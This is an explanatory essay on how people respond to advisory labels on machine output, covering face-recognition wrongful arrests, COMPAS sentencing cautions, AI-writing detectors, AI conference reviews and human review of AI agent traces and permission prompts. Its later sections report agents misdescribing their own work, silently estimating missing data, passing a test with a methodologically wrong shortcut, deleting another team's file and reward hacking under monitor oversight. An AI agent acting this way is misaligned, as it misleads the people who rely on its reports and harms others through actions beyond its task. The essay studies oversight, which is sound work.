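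The settlement required Detroit to audit its earlier cases by finding every arrest since 2017 that followed a face match and recording whether independent evidence supported it. The police department told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the audit but did not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

### Matches that arrived without a warning

Two more recent cases concern warnings that may never have reached the person who acted on the match. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from Robert Dillon's home in Fort Myers. A sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office emailed the investigating officer that a search had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Dillon's complaint alleges that the search used phone photos of a computer screen showing security footage, and that the email did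 not describe the match as only a lead or mention the other candidates.

The officer phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Police then showed six photos to the restaurant's manager, who had been working that night and knew the suspect as a regular customer. She wrote that she was 100% sure the suspect was Dillon. A search of licence plate cameras found neither of his vehicles in the county around the date of the incident.

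According to the complaint, the officer's warrant application included the 93% figure and the manager's pick but omitted the camera search, Dillon's denial and the manager's description of the suspect as a regular. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges two months later. The police dispute that the face match was the only reason for the arrest. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) reports that police say two witnesses picked Dillon's photo, whereas the complaint describes one.

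Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy that matches were "strictly investigative leads". It required officers to rely on the agency's "own identity determination" and not solely on the search result. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could think a line-up satisfied this requirement. If the allegation about the email is right, Dillon's case is evidence against relying on a general policy, but it can't show that a warning beside the match would have failed.

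In Kimberlee Williams's case, which is unrelated to the Detroit case, an investigator passed on a lead without even saying that a computer had produced it. According to the ACLU's letter, he worked for a bank and was looking for a woman who had withdrawn money from other people's accounts in Maryland. In March 2020 he told one county's police that face recognition software had suggested Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. Ten days later he wrote to a detective in another county, Anne Arundel, that "the impostor was recognized as Kimberlee Williams", without mentioning the software.

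The ACLU alleges that the Anne Arundel detective copied this sentence into her report, compared Williams's old arrest photos with the bank's footage, and sought a warrant. A detective from the first county had emailed her and others to say that he did not know how the bank had identified Williams and wanted a separate check. Williams was arrested in June 2021 and spent six months in jail before prosecutors in all three counties had dropped their charges.

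The bank investigator's second message left out the source of the lead, much as the university's security analysts left an AI's statements of doubt out of some of their reports. Detroit addresses this problem by requiring officers to attach the whole lead report to a warrant request, but this depends on police having the report.

### The dispute over whether warnings have failed

Wessler argues that boilerplate warnings do not work and that governments should ban police from using face recognition. The ACLU of Maryland adds that police had received such warnings in most of the known wrongful arrests. Wessler acknowledges that nobody knows why the warnings failed, but he suggests possible reasons, including trust in computers, poor training, pressure to close cases, racism and a lack of consequences for officers.

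The Pinellas sheriff's office blames the officers who misused the leads. Dillon originally also sued the Pinellas sheriff (*Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint*, 2026), but the amended complaint no longer names the sheriff. The office told ABC News that its training describes face recognition as "an investigative tool only" and that results are "never 'matches'" (Hipos and Yu, 2026, *Man sues law enforcement*). It said that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause based solely on a search result, and that he was liable. The office also called it "a people problem" and said that the local police had agreed to send officers for training before they used the system (Biometric Update, *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*).

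This reply may be right about who is legally responsible, but it doesn't show that the safeguards work, since a label is supposed to prevent officers from misusing a lead. Training people before they run searches may also not reach the officers who act on the results. According to Dillon's complaint, the investigating officer in his case received the match by email from someone at another agency.

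Known wrongful arrests can't show how often warnings fail, because when a detective reads a warning, checks an alibi and drops the lead, there is usually no lawsuit or news report. As of April 2024, Wessler had counted at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States. Dillon's July 2026 complaint cited 15, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photos. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another innocent man whom Jacksonville officers pursued.

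Detroit's figures give an idea of how many such cases there could be. Police there requested 115 searches in 2020, and about 60% of them, or roughly 69, produced a possible match. If half of those matches were wrong, police received about 35 wrong names that year. Only three wrongful arrests are publicly known from all the years Detroit has used the technology. Detectives may have dropped most wrong leads because of the warning, or because they found contrary evidence they would have looked for anyway. Some wrongful arrests may also not be publicly known.

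The cases therefore show that a prominent warning can fail to prevent a wrongful arrest, but they don't show that warnings have no effect. Even a warning that prevented most mistakes would leave some wrongful arrests, and those are the cases that reach the courts.

### The cautions in *State v. Loomis*

Judges also receive computer predictions that they are not supposed to treat as decisive. COMPAS, a commercial program, uses criminal records and an interview to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including trying to flee from a traffic officer. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison.

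Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not examine the company's formula, the score was based on how groups of people behave, and the calculation used his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records behind his score, even if he could not see how the program weighed them. The sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence and had said it would have been the same without COMPAS. The court also accepted that including sex could make the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex in choosing the sentence.

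The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how long the sentence is. It may help a judge assess whether an offender could live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not decide that question alone. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that gives a judge COMPAS scores must include these cautions, in substance:

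- The company treats COMPAS as a trade secret and has not disclosed how it weighs different factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need regular monitoring and updating.
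- The developers designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These cautions are more informative than "advisory only", because each gives a reason for doubt. But a judge still can't tell how much to discount a score. If COMPAS rates a Black defendant 8 out of 10, the third caution doesn't indicate whether 7 or 4 would be more accurate, or whether the score needs correcting at all.

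A 2017 case note in the *Harvard Law Review* similarly argued that the cautions were unlikely to make judges properly sceptical, because they did not convey how strong the criticisms were and judges lacked the information to evaluate the program. It added that judges face pressure to use risk scores. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome in *Loomis*, complained that the court itself did not understand COMPAS well enough.

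The limits on use are also hard to apply. The score is allowed to inform a judge's decision about whether someone can live safely in the community, but not the decision to imprison them. Yet a judge who decides that someone cannot live there safely has largely decided on prison. The requirement for independent reasons has a weakness similar to that of the line-up. Criminal history, for instance, is already part of the COMPAS calculation, so a judge who cites a high score and a long criminal record may be counting some of the same facts twice. A judge who sees the score first may also interpret the rest of the file in light of it, as research on anchoring would predict.

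### An experiment with the Wisconsin cautions

Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the court's solution in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). Their 878 participants were Americans with jury experience, not judges. They decided whether to grant bail in 50 real past cases where the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

The cautions changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and their confidence in those estimates, but did not change their bail decisions. Participants also did not get better at identifying the people who reoffended. Rewriting the cautions in plain language and adding that the program's accuracy was low made little difference. The study tests wording better than any of the police cases do, because participants saw machine predictions both with and without the cautions.

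One version, which combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, did make people follow the program less. But they became less likely to follow its advice when that advice was closer to the truth.

Judges, who have to give reasons and may already have an opinion of COMPAS, might respond differently. The experiment also concerned bail, while the Wisconsin cautions apply to sentencing. Its results cast doubt on whether the cautions improve decisions, but don't rule out a small benefit in court.

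No published study seems to have isolated the effect of the cautions by comparing Wisconsin sentences before and after the ruling. Isolating it would be difficult because the court introduced the cautions and the limits on use at the same time.

Data from Kentucky suggest that judges may not rely on risk scores as much as the *Loomis* cautions imply. Starting in 2011, the state required judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding on pretrial release. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the change produced only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Kentucky used a different tool for a different decision than in *Loomis*. But where judges already give a score little weight, a caution has little overreliance to correct and could make them ignore useful predictions.

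## AI-writing reports read by teachers and AI reviews read by a conference committee

University teachers and conference reviewers also receive machine output that they are not supposed to treat as decisive. Teachers often get a percentage showing how much of a student's paper a detector attributes to AI, and an experiment measured how much this percentage affects the grades they give. The people judging papers for a large AI conference in 2026 got an AI-written review of each paper that reached the full review stage. The conference surveyed people's opinions of these reviews but did not measure the reviews' effect on decisions.

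### What Turnitin tells teachers

Turnitin sells software that checks student work. Its AI-writing report gives the percentage of a paper's prose that its model classifies as likely AI-generated, and highlights those passages. Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* warns that the model can misidentify human writing, and that teachers should not treat its results as "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". Turnitin's *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?* recommends using a high score to start a conversation with the student.

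The percentage, like the similarity score of a face match, is easy to misread. A score of 87% means that the model classified 87% of the prose as AI-written, not that there is an 87% chance that AI wrote the paper.

Turnitin hides low scores rather than just warning teachers about them. In its tests, the company found more false positives below 20%, so the report shows an asterisk instead of any figure from 1% to 19% and highlights no text. This prevents teachers from giving the exact figure too much weight.

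The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* explains that, since August 2025, scores have also appeared in a column in the list of submissions. Teachers must scroll through and accept a disclaimer once before they can read the column. A teacher marking essays the following spring may therefore have last read the disclaimer months ago, and she can see a student's score before opening the paper.

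### The same paper with four different reports

Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese essay on online education, which the researchers had written to be of medium quality. Each teacher first saw a report from an invented detector that put the essay's AI content at either 7% or 87%. About half the teachers at each percentage also saw four conventional-sounding sentences marked in red, which the report presented as needing manual review. The survey platform assigned teachers to the four versions at random.

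| Report | Mark (out of 100) | Logical structure (1–7) | Intention to intervene (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, plain | 73.3 | 4.49 | 3.40 |
| 7%, red | 71.9 | 4.37 | 3.72 |
| 87%, plain | 60.6 | 3.53 | 4.89 |
| 87%, red | 51.6 | 2.89 | 5.66 |

Teachers who saw an 87% report without highlighting gave the paper 12.7 points less than those who saw a 7% report. Adding red highlighting made no significant difference to the mark at 7%, but lowered it by another 9 points at 87%. If the pass mark were 60, the paper would on average have just passed with the plain 87% report and failed with the highlighted one.

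The experiment had no group without a report, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the high figure lowering marks and how much from the low figure raising them.

Some of the drop may have been deliberate, since a teacher who believes AI wrote most of a paper has a reason to give less credit for originality. This doesn't explain why the rating for logical structure also fell by about a point, because an argument is equally clear whoever wrote it. The percentage may have anchored teachers' judgment of the text itself. Or teachers may have used every question to express the same overall opinion, since their answers about originality, language and structure were extremely consistent with one another.

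A caution about misconduct decisions may leave much of the detector's influence intact. A teacher can follow Turnitin's advice and accuse nobody, but still give the paper a much lower mark because of the score. The student may never learn that the score affected the mark.

### When a request to check looks like an accusation

The red version combined colour with wording, so the experiment can't show which of them lowered the marks. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also recommend that developers replace "high risk" with more neutral wording such as "manual review recommended". That may be an improvement, but the version that lowered the paper's mark by 9 points included a request for manual review.

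One hypothesis is that teachers read a request to check a paper as a sign of guilt. A system that requests manual review of only some papers presumably selects them for a reason. Suppose AI wrote most of the text in 100 out of 1,000 papers, and the system requests a review of 80 of those and 90 of the other 900. A request then raises the chance that AI wrote most of a paper from 10% to 47%, so a teacher can reasonably treat it as evidence. But if the score of 87% led to the request, she would be wrong to count the request as additional evidence.

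The marked sentences could add to the problem, because a teacher who follows the report's instructions will reread them, notice that they sound formulaic, and may feel she has confirmed the finding. But students write formulaic sentences too, which is why the researchers included these four. Like a police line-up that follows a face search, this check will tend to support the software's finding whether or not it is right.

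At 7%, the red version slightly increased teachers' intention to intervene and lowered their ratings of the paper's language, even though the report showed little AI content. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but colour alone could also have caused it. A direct test would vary the colour and the wording separately. Researchers could also tell some teachers that every paper gets a manual review, since a request that applies to everyone gives no reason to suspect a particular student.

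### From one essay to ordinary marking

These effects may not be the same size in ordinary marking. All the results come from one student paper, and no outside raters confirmed that it was medium quality. The percentages were extreme, and Turnitin would not have displayed the 7%. Du and colleagues expect smaller effects from intermediate scores and from teachers who know their students. Only 16 of the 214 teachers had ever used an AI detector or a similar tool, so most had little experience of how often such software is wrong.

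Teachers also only rated how likely they would be to intervene by requiring a revision, reminding the student about rules on AI, or asking how the student had written the paper. Nobody observed what they would do with a real student. A stronger intention to ask questions doesn't necessarily show bias either, because Turnitin recommends such conversations.

The experiment is good evidence that a detector's report can change a grade. The researchers made up both percentages, so it can't show whether teachers distinguish correct reports from mistaken ones. It also didn't compare reports with and without a caution like Turnitin's, so it doesn't show whether an advisory label would reduce the effect on grades.

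Du and colleagues suggest that teachers mark the paper before they open the report. They did not test this, but it would at least record the mark the paper would have received without the report.

### AI reviews without scores

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) used a similar order for some of the people judging papers for its 2026 conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly identified AI review alongside the human ones. The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 to examine each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance, then criticise and revise its own draft. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

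Each AI review contained a synopsis, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and references. According to the FAQ in AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System*, the reviews could not include scores, ratings or recommendations, and humans would make all the decisions. The FAQ also described the AI review as factual and left subjective judgments to people. Readers could still guess from a long list of serious weaknesses that the AI's overall assessment was negative, just as they could guess the assessment behind the security display that listed evidence without giving a verdict.

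How people could use the AI review depended on their role. Under AAAI's instructions, ordinary reviewers could not see it until they had written their own reviews. They could then revise their reviews and ratings and say whether they agreed with the AI's points, but they could not copy those points.

Senior committee members, who recommend which papers to accept, saw the AI review as soon as it was ready. In the first phase, they read it together with two human reviews before recommending which papers should go on to the second. Authors could respond only in the second phase, so if the AI misread an equation, the mistake could contribute to a first-phase rejection before they could correct it.

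AAAI has continued the pilot for its 2027 conference. The call for papers describes the AI review as "non-decisional" and gives it no "formal role" beyond being visible to reviewers and committee members. Those readers include the people who make the decisions, so the AI review can still influence the outcome.

### What the survey measured

Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and committee members, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements about a review, from −2 to 2. AI reviews were rated better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantages in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors, and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions.

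Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions about AI reviews may have been more likely to answer.

These answers don't show how much the AI reviews affected acceptance decisions. University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2025), the information page for survey participants, gives the survey's purpose as comparing the usefulness and factual accuracy of human and AI reviews. A committee member might admire a thorough AI review but make the same recommendation she would have made without it. Another might find the review long and pedantic, but remember one alleged error when choosing between two borderline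 papers.

Only 13.8% of reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% disagreed that it had. But 1,305 of the group's 1,434 responses came from ordinary reviewers, who had already written their own reviews. The other 129 came from the senior members and area chairs who read the AI review before making their first recommendations. People may also misjudge what influenced them, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

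Evidence about the quality of AI reviews helps show how much weight they deserve, but not how much the committee gave them. In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in copies of published papers, and their system caught 64% of them. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than high-quality human ones on every measure they could construct. If that holds for conference papers, a committee that disregards a "non-decisional" review may be losing good advice.

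### A comparison that would show the reviews' weight

AAAI could count how many reviewers changed their ratings after the AI review became visible. However, reviewers saw the other human reviews at the same stage, and then the authors' response, so any of these could have changed their minds. Every paper also had an AI review, so there were no similar papers without one for comparison.

A randomised trial could solve this problem. The conference would generate an AI review for every paper but show the committee only half of them. Independent readers would sort all the AI reviews, including the hidden ones, into favourable and critical, because showing the reviews could help some papers and harm others without changing the overall acceptance rate. The table uses invented numbers to show what the results might look like if half the reviews were favourable.

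| AI review | Accepted if favourable | Accepted if critical | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the committee | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Shown to the committee | 34% | 16% | 25% |

Papers with favourable AI reviews are accepted more often even when the committee never sees those reviews, because people notice some of the same strengths and flaws. In this example, showing the committee the reviews widens the gap in acceptance rates between favourably and unfavourably reviewed papers from 10 points to 18. The extra 8 points measure the AI reviews' influence, even though the overall acceptance rate stays the same.

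Measuring a label's effect would require a further comparison among the papers whose AI reviews the committee sees. Half of those reviews could be labelled only "AI-generated", while the other half could also carry a warning that they might contain errors and must not settle the decision. If the warning reduced the reviews' influence, the committee's decisions on papers with favourable and critical reviews would differ less in the second group. Experts would also need to check a sample of the AI's criticisms to find out whether the committee gave less weight to the wrong ones in particular or to all of them.

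Large conferences can run randomised trials of this kind. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned some papers and reviewers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) to one of two policies. One banned reviewers from using language models, and the other allowed them to use the models for limited tasks, such as understanding a paper or polishing a review. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other.

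That trial tested what reviewers were allowed to use, so it didn't measure how much influence AAAI's official AI reviews had. However, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered a later survey reported using a language model anyway. If AAAI ran a trial that hid half of its AI reviews, some reviewers might generate their own, and the trial would then underestimate an AI review's influence.

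## People checking the work of AI agents

An advisory label is meant to send a reviewer to the evidence, but when a finding comes from an AI agent, the agent has also written much of that evidence. An agent turns a goal into a plan and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The person who set the goal may return an hour later and have to decide whether to accept the result.

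### What the reviewer sees

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web and runs code, gives its user a typical set of materials. It first proposes a plan, which the user can edit. As it works, it keeps a trace of each action and the reason for it, and takes screenshots at regular intervals. It groups the actions under short summaries, asks permission before steps that can't be undone, and ends with a final answer.

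The screenshots in an agent's trace show the web pages themselves, but most of the rest is a language model's description of its own work, which can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes someone ordering a pizza who read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two.

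Traces can also be too long to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Some oversight happens before the agent finishes. The 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* set limits in advance, worked on plans with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. In a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), reported in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 42.1% of software practitioners said they sometimes skimped on or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of limited time, fatigue or too much information.

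### Ten wrong answers in twelve attempts

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once, asking the agent to put a pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again.

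Participants working with the agent got the wrong result in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task, and ten of 12 at the aquarium task. The most common fault on the aquarium task, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

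The study shows how people miss such errors, but it's a poor guide to how often they do. Even if the 12 attempts were a random sample of attempts at similar tasks, the true failure rate could be from about 52% to 98%. The researchers also chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, and nobody did the tasks without the agent for comparison.

### A flowchart, citations and a checklist

Participants had found the trace wordy and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation version explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions. The full trace remained available in all three.

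Each participant judged nine answers, three with each summary. Two of every three were wrong.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The gap between 39% and 65% is six judgments out of 23. Each summary was also used with different tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. On average, participants liked the specification best but thought the original trace would help them most with checking.

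The ticks were only as reliable as the trace. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand, and if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, they ticked it. Software that built a checklist from the trace would have the same problem.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web.

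The results use *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that differences in seconds and in confidence ratings can be compared. Participants who caught an error took an average of 271 seconds with the original trace and 230 with the new interface. Dividing the difference (41.2 seconds before rounding) by the standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds gives 0.67, which a correction for small samples reduces to 0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

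| Outcome | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The slight gain in accuracy came from participants rejecting fewer right answers, not from finding more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but rejected two right answers with the original trace and none with the new interface.

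Twelve people are too few to settle any of these effects. Everyone used both interfaces, which reduces the influence of differences between individuals, but the interval for accuracy still includes both a large improvement and a medium-sized loss. The new interface may therefore help people catch more errors, or it may lead them to catch fewer. The interval for time is consistent with no effect. The interval for confidence only just excludes no effect, and it is based on 11 missed errors per interface, some of them missed by the same people. The rise in misplaced confidence is a reason to test such designs carefully, and the researchers suspect that the column of green ticks contributed to it.

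*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a larger study, found a similar mismatch between confidence and performance. In it, 36 people oversaw agents on several tasks. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though their success at finding defects varied widely.

### When a sensible process stands in for a right answer

Among participants in the second study who accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason was that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that they might have taken a similar approach. Others were reassured because the agent had supplied evidence, whether or not that evidence supported the answer.

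Sensible steps are a good sign only if agents that go wrong usually take steps that don't look sensible. Suppose an agent is right on 70% of tasks, and its steps look sensible in 95% of the runs where it is right and 85% of the runs where it is wrong. Seeing sensible steps then raises the chance of a right answer from 70% to 72%. A reviewer who assumes that only 20% of wrong runs look sensible would put the chance at 92%.

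Language models are good at writing sensible plans, and many of the errors in these studies happened when the agent carried them out. On the recipe task, for example, the agent usually failed because it didn't scroll down to the appetisers. "Search the recipe site for tuna appetisers" would look fine in a flowchart whether or not the agent scrolled. As with a benign verdict in the phishing trial, the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Participants in the third study often checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

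This could weaken an instruction such as "AI-generated, verify before use". A reviewer who follows it will open the trace, find sensible steps, and perhaps feel surer of a wrong answer. None of these studies varied a warning, so this is a conjecture. But the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* ran tests and inspected outputs without ever producing the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect.

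### Fruit flies in a computational biology laboratory

Checking only the answer, and not how the agent reached it, is also risky, as Passi and Singh found during fieldwork for Data & Society, a research institute. They observed biologists and computer scientists who test coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies.

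The agent's figures fell within the test's tolerance, so they would have passed an automatic check. When the team reconstructed the agent's work, they found that it had used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and with a less typical fly the numbers would have been wrong too.

The biologists examined what the agent had done with the data, while flowchart readers see a description of it. This difference accounts for the seeming conflict with the flowchart result, where attention to the process misled people. A description such as "compare average speeds with the light on and off" would have been a fair summary of both the correct method and the shortcut.

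The project's lead researcher also used quicker checks. Another task was to label each video frame by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging forward. He began by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, the analysis has gone wrong at an earlier stage. This check takes seconds and doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work.

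But some errors don't show up in the plot. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another language, numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame. The code still runs, the legs still alternate and the plot looks normal. To find the error, someone has to compare the labels with individual frames, which people are unlikely to do unless they already suspect it.

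The team also disagreed about how much of the method to write into the agent's instructions. A detailed prompt gives a reviewer more definite steps to check, but it takes work to write, and the project's supervisor worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into what was supposed to be a test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with minimal ones, but it cost more to run.

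These reviewers were unusually well placed to check the work because they had designed the tasks, knew roughly what the answers should be, and treated checking as their job. A scientist who asks an agent a question nobody has answered has no tolerance range to compare the result with. The fieldwork covers cases from one laboratory, so it can show which errors remain after a check but not how common they are.

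### What a 97% approval rate means

Agents also show permission prompts while they work. Each prompt is much like an advisory label on a single action, since the software proposes a command and a person must decide whether to run it. A programmer may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both posts promote a feature that replaces most of these prompts with an automatic reviewer, and Anthropic interprets the high rates as a sign that many people click without reading.

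The approval rate alone can't establish how well someone reviews requests. If three in every 100 requests deserve refusal, a person who refuses exactly those three and a person who refuses three at random will both approve 97%, but the second will let through nearly all the bad ones.

Some evidence suggests that people become habituated to permission requests. A third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about these requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. However, 76.6% of those surveyed said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, so carelessness about routine requests may not extend to dangerous ones.

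Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which shows they can say no. But people may reject a plan because they want a different design, which is a much more common reason than danger.

Most requests also appear to be harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar automatic reviewer at OpenAI. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, 720 would have required a person's approval under the older system, and the automatic reviewer approved 713 of them. At Cursor, another maker of coding software, the automatic reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*). If these systems are roughly right, a careful person would approve 96% to 99% of such requests.

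People may also be unable to judge a prompt even when they read it carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classifies 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and attributes 31 of them partly to uninformative prompts. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

The published rates also leave out users who are no longer asked for permission. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Experienced users in particular tend to let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the share of sessions with full automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% among experienced ones, who also interrupt the agent more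 often.

### Separating habituation from harmless requests

To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to establish which requests should have been refused and count approvals of those separately. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, did this with a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and shopping. In one group, 34 people without a software background approved or denied each of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them.

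They approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the others. If only one request in 100 had gone too far, the same people would have approved about 94% of all requests, close to Anthropic's earlier figure, while still refusing most of the excessive ones. A high approval rate is therefore compatible with fairly selective review. (Going beyond the task isn't always harmful, and 30 of the 34 were happy for the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight.)

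Asking people for approval less often did not make them more selective. In a second group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions itself and sent the other ten actions to people, including all seven that went too far. People approved 46% of those seven. But participants spent only a couple of minutes making decisions, which is too short to show much about habituation.

In a test with longer sessions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

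This is direct evidence that people miss dangerous requests, and the decline is what habituation would produce. But 83% approved the command even early on, so repetition within the session can't be the main reason they approved it. Some testers may have already been in the habit of approving requests. Others may not have cared, because the environment was built for the study and none of their own files were at risk. The post also doesn't give the testers' refusal rate for harmless commands, so we can't tell from the 13.6% how well they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones.

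A better test would take place in developers' own work over several weeks. Researchers would swap dangerous-looking commands and equally unfamiliar harmless ones into the prompts at random points, without running any of them. If habituation is the problem, people should refuse fewer of the dangerous commands as the weeks pass. If they refuse few from the first day but spend time reading them, the prompts are probably too hard to understand. Researchers could also show half the developers prompts with an explicit warning, and measure whether it raises refusals of only the dangerous commands or of both kinds, and whether the effect lasts beyond the first week.

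## How an oversight dashboard for AI agents could present uncertain signals

An organisation that runs thousands of agent tasks a day can't have people read every trace, but an automatic monitor, usually another language model, can read them and send suspicious runs to a dashboard, where a person decides what to do. Suppose a coding agent finishes a task and the dashboard shows "Possible cheating, unverified". How likely it is that the agent cheated depends partly on how often similar agents cheat, and the message doesn't include that rate.

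### The same flag on two models

Cheating here means reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's checks while violating its intent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a file another team was still using.

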